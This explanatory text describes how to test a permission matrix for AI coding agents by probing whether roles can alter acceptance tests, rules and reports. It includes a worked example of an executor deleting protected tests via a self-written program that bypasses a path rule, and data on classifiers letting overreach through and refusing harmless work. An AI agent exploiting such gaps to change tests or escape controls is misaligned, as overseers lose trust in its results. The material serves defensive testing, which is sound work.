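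## Testing the matrix and weighing its cost

A matrix and a settings file don't prove that the executor can't change the acceptance test for 31 January. Whoever has to accept or reject the invoicing system can find out by having each role try to change the test on a throwaway copy of the project, then checking the files.

### The 129 probes

A probe is one attempt by one role to change one file. There are three roles and five path classes. Each role tries four routes: the harness's edit tool, the shell, an agent it starts, and a program it wrote. On each route it tries to write to a file and to delete one, since Jing's sandbox showed that a control can block the first and allow the second. That makes

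3 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 120

probes, and the nine spawn cells add one each. The tester should write down the expected results first:

| Probe | Should succeed | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Role changes the file itself, by three routes | 18 | 72 |
| Role starts an agent that changes the file | 4 | 26 |
| Role starts another role | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 24 | 105 |

The four successes in the second row belong to the supervisor, which may start an executor that changes source or a checker that changes reports. The count of 18 in the first row is based on every role having all three direct routes. If the checker has no shell, its shell probes can't succeed, and the tester records the route as absent.

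A real model might decline to attempt some of these changes, which would leave the harness untested. Joshi tests with a scripted provider, a small program that takes the model's place and returns prepared replies. Here it would return the forbidden tool call. Eisenach and colleagues similarly assume in L3M's threat model that a planted instruction always succeeds and only the agent's grant limits the damage. A scripted provider can also record what it receives, so the tester can check that the supervisor's own words never reach the checker.

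Each probe needs a fresh session. In auto mode, Claude Code stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, according to Anthropic. A tester who ran all the probes in one session might record dozens of refusals caused by this limit rather than by the matrix.

The 120 file probes are a minimum. Joshi's rule is to try writing to each protected path with every tool in every mode. Most harnesses have several tools that can write, and a harness with four permission modes needs 480 probes even if it has only one tool of each kind. The list of tools should come from the harness's own register, because a list made by hand will miss a new tool or one whose path argument has an unusual name. Joshi also tries renaming a protected file or its parent folder and making links to the file.

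The modes tested must include the one the team uses. Joshi's engine had two modes, but the default test run covered only one. Tests for the other were failing, and nobody noticed while the default run passed.

### Check the files, not the reported verdict

Before each probe, the tester uses an account the agents can't use to record a hash of every file, then checks the files against those hashes afterwards. For the acceptance tests, the check should include the branch, because the executor could have committed an altered copy there.

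The harness's own report isn't good enough evidence that a command has stopped. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command after four seconds. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command kept running and finished in all three trials. In another run, the harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but that command also finished. A tester who relied on these messages would record two refusals even though the files had changed.

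The tester should wait for every process started by a tool to end before comparing. In 15 of Joshi's 88 one-shot runs, such processes were still running a second after the harness had exited.

### Switch off one control at a time

If the executor tries to change an acceptance test through the shell and fails, the path rule or the sandbox may have stopped it, or the tester may have misspelled the path. Repeating the attempt with the sandbox off shows whether the path rule is enough by itself, and repeating it with the path rule off shows whether the sandbox is.

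When two controls each block the same action, switching off only one changes nothing. The tester therefore also needs a run with every control off, in which each probe should succeed unless the role lacks the route the probe uses. Any other probe that fails is broken. Testing path rules, a sandbox and separate accounts takes five runs: one with all three on, three with a single control off, and one with all three off. The 120 file probes then become 600 attempts, which is practical only with a script.

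Joshi tests the tests in a similar way, by planting small mistakes in a throwaway copy of the harness. If no test catches a mistake, a test is missing.

### Reading a table with one failed cell

In this invented result for the executor and the acceptance tests, the path rule and the sandbox have separate settings, the tests are on their own disk volume, and no other role has a shell.

| Route | Write | Delete | Write, path rule off | Delete, path rule off |
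|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit tool | refused | refused | file changed | file deleted |
| Shell | refused | refused | refused | file deleted |
| Started agent | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Program the executor wrote | refused | **file deleted** | refused | file deleted |

With all controls on, the other 119 file probes gave the expected result. The executor needs only one route, so scoring this as 99% would be a mistake. Joshi gives each checklist item the verdict of its worst tested part. By that rule, the verdict is that the executor can delete acceptance tests, and the tester should reject the system until someone closes the route.

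The last two columns show where the fault is. With the path rule off, the sandbox still blocks writes through the shell and through the executor's program, but it doesn't block deletions through either. So the path rule alone was preventing deletion through the shell, by recognising the command, and it can't recognise a deletion inside a program. The team should make the sandbox block deletions on that volume, since a longer list of forbidden commands would leave the same gap.

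After the repair, every test in the table needs to be run again, because a stricter sandbox could also stop the executor from deleting old source files. Blocking a permitted action is less dangerous than allowing a forbidden one, but it is still a fault if it stops people working.

### When to repeat the test

Joshi keeps the table of verdicts and reruns it after every change. Results that the change shouldn't affect must stay the same, and someone has to approve each one that differs. For the invoicing project, a change means a new version of the harness, a new tool or tool server, an edit to the rules, or a move to another machine.

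A vendor can also change the result without any action by the team. Anthropic announced that from 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already set a default. In that mode a classifier takes over most approvals, so the reviewer could change for a team that hadn't set a default.

### Refused work and lost time

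A system that blocks every action would stop all 105 probes that should fail, so the tester also needs a fixed set of ordinary tasks. Joshi describes a change that hid credential files from commands and file tools. It passed a security review in which the reviewers measured only what it blocked. Later tests of ordinary work showed that an agent started in a subfolder couldn't read the project's own environment file, and that some projects had lost theirs entirely. Jing's sandbox, which refused about one legitimate task in nine, had a similar mismatch between two lists of permitted folders.

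Stricter checks usually refuse more harmless work. Claude Code's classifier has a fast first stage that tends to block and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic measured both on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases of overreach:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

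The second stage cuts wrong refusals from about one in 12 harmless actions to one in 250, but it raises the share of overreach that gets through from 6.6% to 17%. Those two percentages are rough because the sample was small.

The harm from a wrong refusal depends on whether the agent can continue. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and can try another way, so a mistake may only lead to a retry. If the harness ended the session instead, even one wrong refusal in 250 would make long unattended tasks impractical.

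Waiting for a person takes longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes an earlier default that required approval for every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. That figure comes from a vendor promoting its own feature, and time between interruptions isn't the same as work completed. Still, one harmless command can easily hold up an agent for an hour if the person who has to approve it has left the desk.

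### L3M's review exchange and what it cost

To save human attention, L3M reviews only some tools. A tool is *tame* if the harness can undo its effects or if a token limited its reach in advance. Agents may use tame tools without review. Editing a project file is tame because the harness saves the old contents first. Pushing to a repository can't be undone, but it is tame if the agent's grant names the repository. An ordinary shell command meets neither condition, so L3M reviews each one by default.

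L3M's reviewer, the model without tools, labels each of these calls safe or wild and may suggest a tame alternative. Whatever the label, the agent can keep the call, withdraw it or switch to another method. If the agent defends a wild call and the reviewer still objects, the decision goes to a person. An unattended session uses a preset answer, which is "no" by default.

For example, an agent that tries to search the source code with a shell command may be pointed to the built-in search tool, which does the same job and needs no review.

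Eisenach and colleagues measured the cost on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a container and an instruction, then tests the final state of the container. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5 and made three attempts per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reviewing. Pass@3 is the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts. The other columns show averages for successful attempts.

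| Configuration | Pass@3 | Model calls | Tokens (millions) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks bypassed | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 | 24.6 |
| L3M with shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 | 25.4 |
| L3M with shell, reviewed, unresolved calls approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 | 30.4 |
| L3M with shell, reviewed, unresolved calls rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 | 28.1 |
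| L3M, tame tools only | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 | 21.6 |
| L3M, tame tools only, no self-written tools | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 | 24.5 |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that agents with only tame tools achieve about two thirds of what they do with the shell, which is correct for pass@3. The gap is wider in successful attempts, of which agents had 18 with tame tools and 34 with the shell, so they were also less reliable without a shell. Letting agents write their own tools, under the rights they already had, made little difference.

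The gap between Claude Code and L3M with an unreviewed shell reflects more than L3M's limited authority, because nobody had tuned L3M's prompts or tools for efficiency and Claude Code's shell could reach the network. Comparing L3M's configurations with each other is more useful, though with only 37 tasks, the difference between 27.0% and 41.7% is about five tasks.

Review made no clear difference to success, but each reviewed call added about 2.6 model calls and a median delay of 8.6 seconds. With review, successful attempts used roughly twice as many model calls and 57% to 66% more tokens, although the reviewer ran on a cheaper model. This overhead comes from reviewing rather than from separating roles, since EvoTrias used fewer tokens when it separated them.

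In return, the exchange would rarely need a person, since the agent and the reviewer failed to agree on only 2.4% of reviewed calls. Shell calls made up 25.1% of all tool calls, so an agent that made 400 tool calls would make about 100 shell calls. A person would have to settle two or three of those, compared with answering about 100 prompts if the system asked about every shell command.

The experiment doesn't show that the reviewer catches dangerous calls. About 90% of the reviewed calls ended with a safe verdict, but the tasks were ordinary and contained no planted instructions, so most of those verdicts may well have been correct. For the invoicing project, it seems better to take the shell away from the supervisor, which rarely needs one, and give the executor a sandboxed shell. Removing the executor's shell could block too much of its work, and reviewing every command might double its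 model calls without providing a firm boundary.

### What people do with approval prompts

Prompts take attention even when people don't read them carefully. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and it later reported 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers blocked only about 17% of them, even before they had seen many prompts in a session. In both accounts, Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative to prompts.

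An independent survey supports this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how they review code and approve actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. A team therefore can't assume that its careful code reviewers are also careful with approval prompts.

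The share of people who often approved actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. People who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions less carefully, and they showed no sign of using more safeguards to compensate.

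The survey relied on self-reports, and most of the sample came from social media and referrals. Its associations don't show what causes careless approval. The self-reports probably understate the problem, since people may not notice what they approve out of habit.

Asking people to make fewer approval decisions looks more promising than asking them to concentrate harder. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In the survey, people who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to carelessly approve four types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that the changed lines give people something concrete to check. In the invoicing project, it is best for a person to review the finished change before a merge and any edits to the tests and rules,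 and to leave routine commands to the sandbox.

In the survey, 63% of respondents found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and 58% said the same about tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. Adding agents adds to that work, even if each agent has the right permissions.

### Exceptions

If the invoice repair also requires a change to `/locale/dates.conf`, which isn't in any of the five classes, default deny stops the executor from editing it. If getting an exception takes days, someone will probably give the executor access to the whole project instead. Broad permissions are already common. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

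An exception should be narrow and dated, come from someone other than the agent that benefits, and end with the task:

```
exception for   executor on task 214
allow           write /locale/dates.conf
reason          month names needed for the invoice repair
issued by       project lead
ends            when task 214 ends, or 17:00 on 12 November 2026
```

A narrow permission covers one file or one exact command. Joshi requires that permission to leave the sandbox apply only to a command that matches the approved one byte for byte. His harness also shows what a permission covers before saving it, and stores it where no model can write.

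L3M bans agents from issuing grants to themselves, but that isn't quite enough here, because a supervisor running out of retries also benefits from an exception for the executor. A person should therefore issue the exception. No exception should let an agent write tests or rules, since a person can make those edits directly.

The end date closes an exception even if its task never formally finishes. L3M, from Eisenach and colleagues, deletes an agent's grants when someone retires the agent. Once the exception has ended and every process from the task has stopped, the tester can repeat the eight probes for that role and file. If a team keeps granting the same exception, it should add the file to a class and test the new matrix.

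### Which cells to enforce first

A team without time for the whole matrix should start with the rules column, because an agent that can write rules can give itself every other permission. The tests column comes next. No agent may write rules or tests, so one boundary around all the agents can protect both, even in a harness where the agents share a sandbox. These two columns contain six of the twelve forbidden write cells.

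The team can then remove the tool for starting agents from the executor and the checker, since neither needs it. This takes a short change to each definition and blocks six of the seven kinds of spawn that the matrix forbids.

Restricting write access to reports takes more work, because the checker needs it but the executor and supervisor must not have it. The team needs either separate accounts or a harness that records the verdict for the checker. Until one of these is in place, a person should approve every merge and ignore any acceptance that an agent could have forged.

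The four remaining write cells would let the supervisor or checker change source, and the executor or checker change the plan. These can wait if the checker receives the user's original request and the merge program accepts only the exact version that passed the tests. An unexpected edit would still have to pass the same checks as any other change.

The same order works for testing. The rules and tests columns account for 48 of the 120 file probes, and the executor's 16 should come first because it has shell access and runs the most code.
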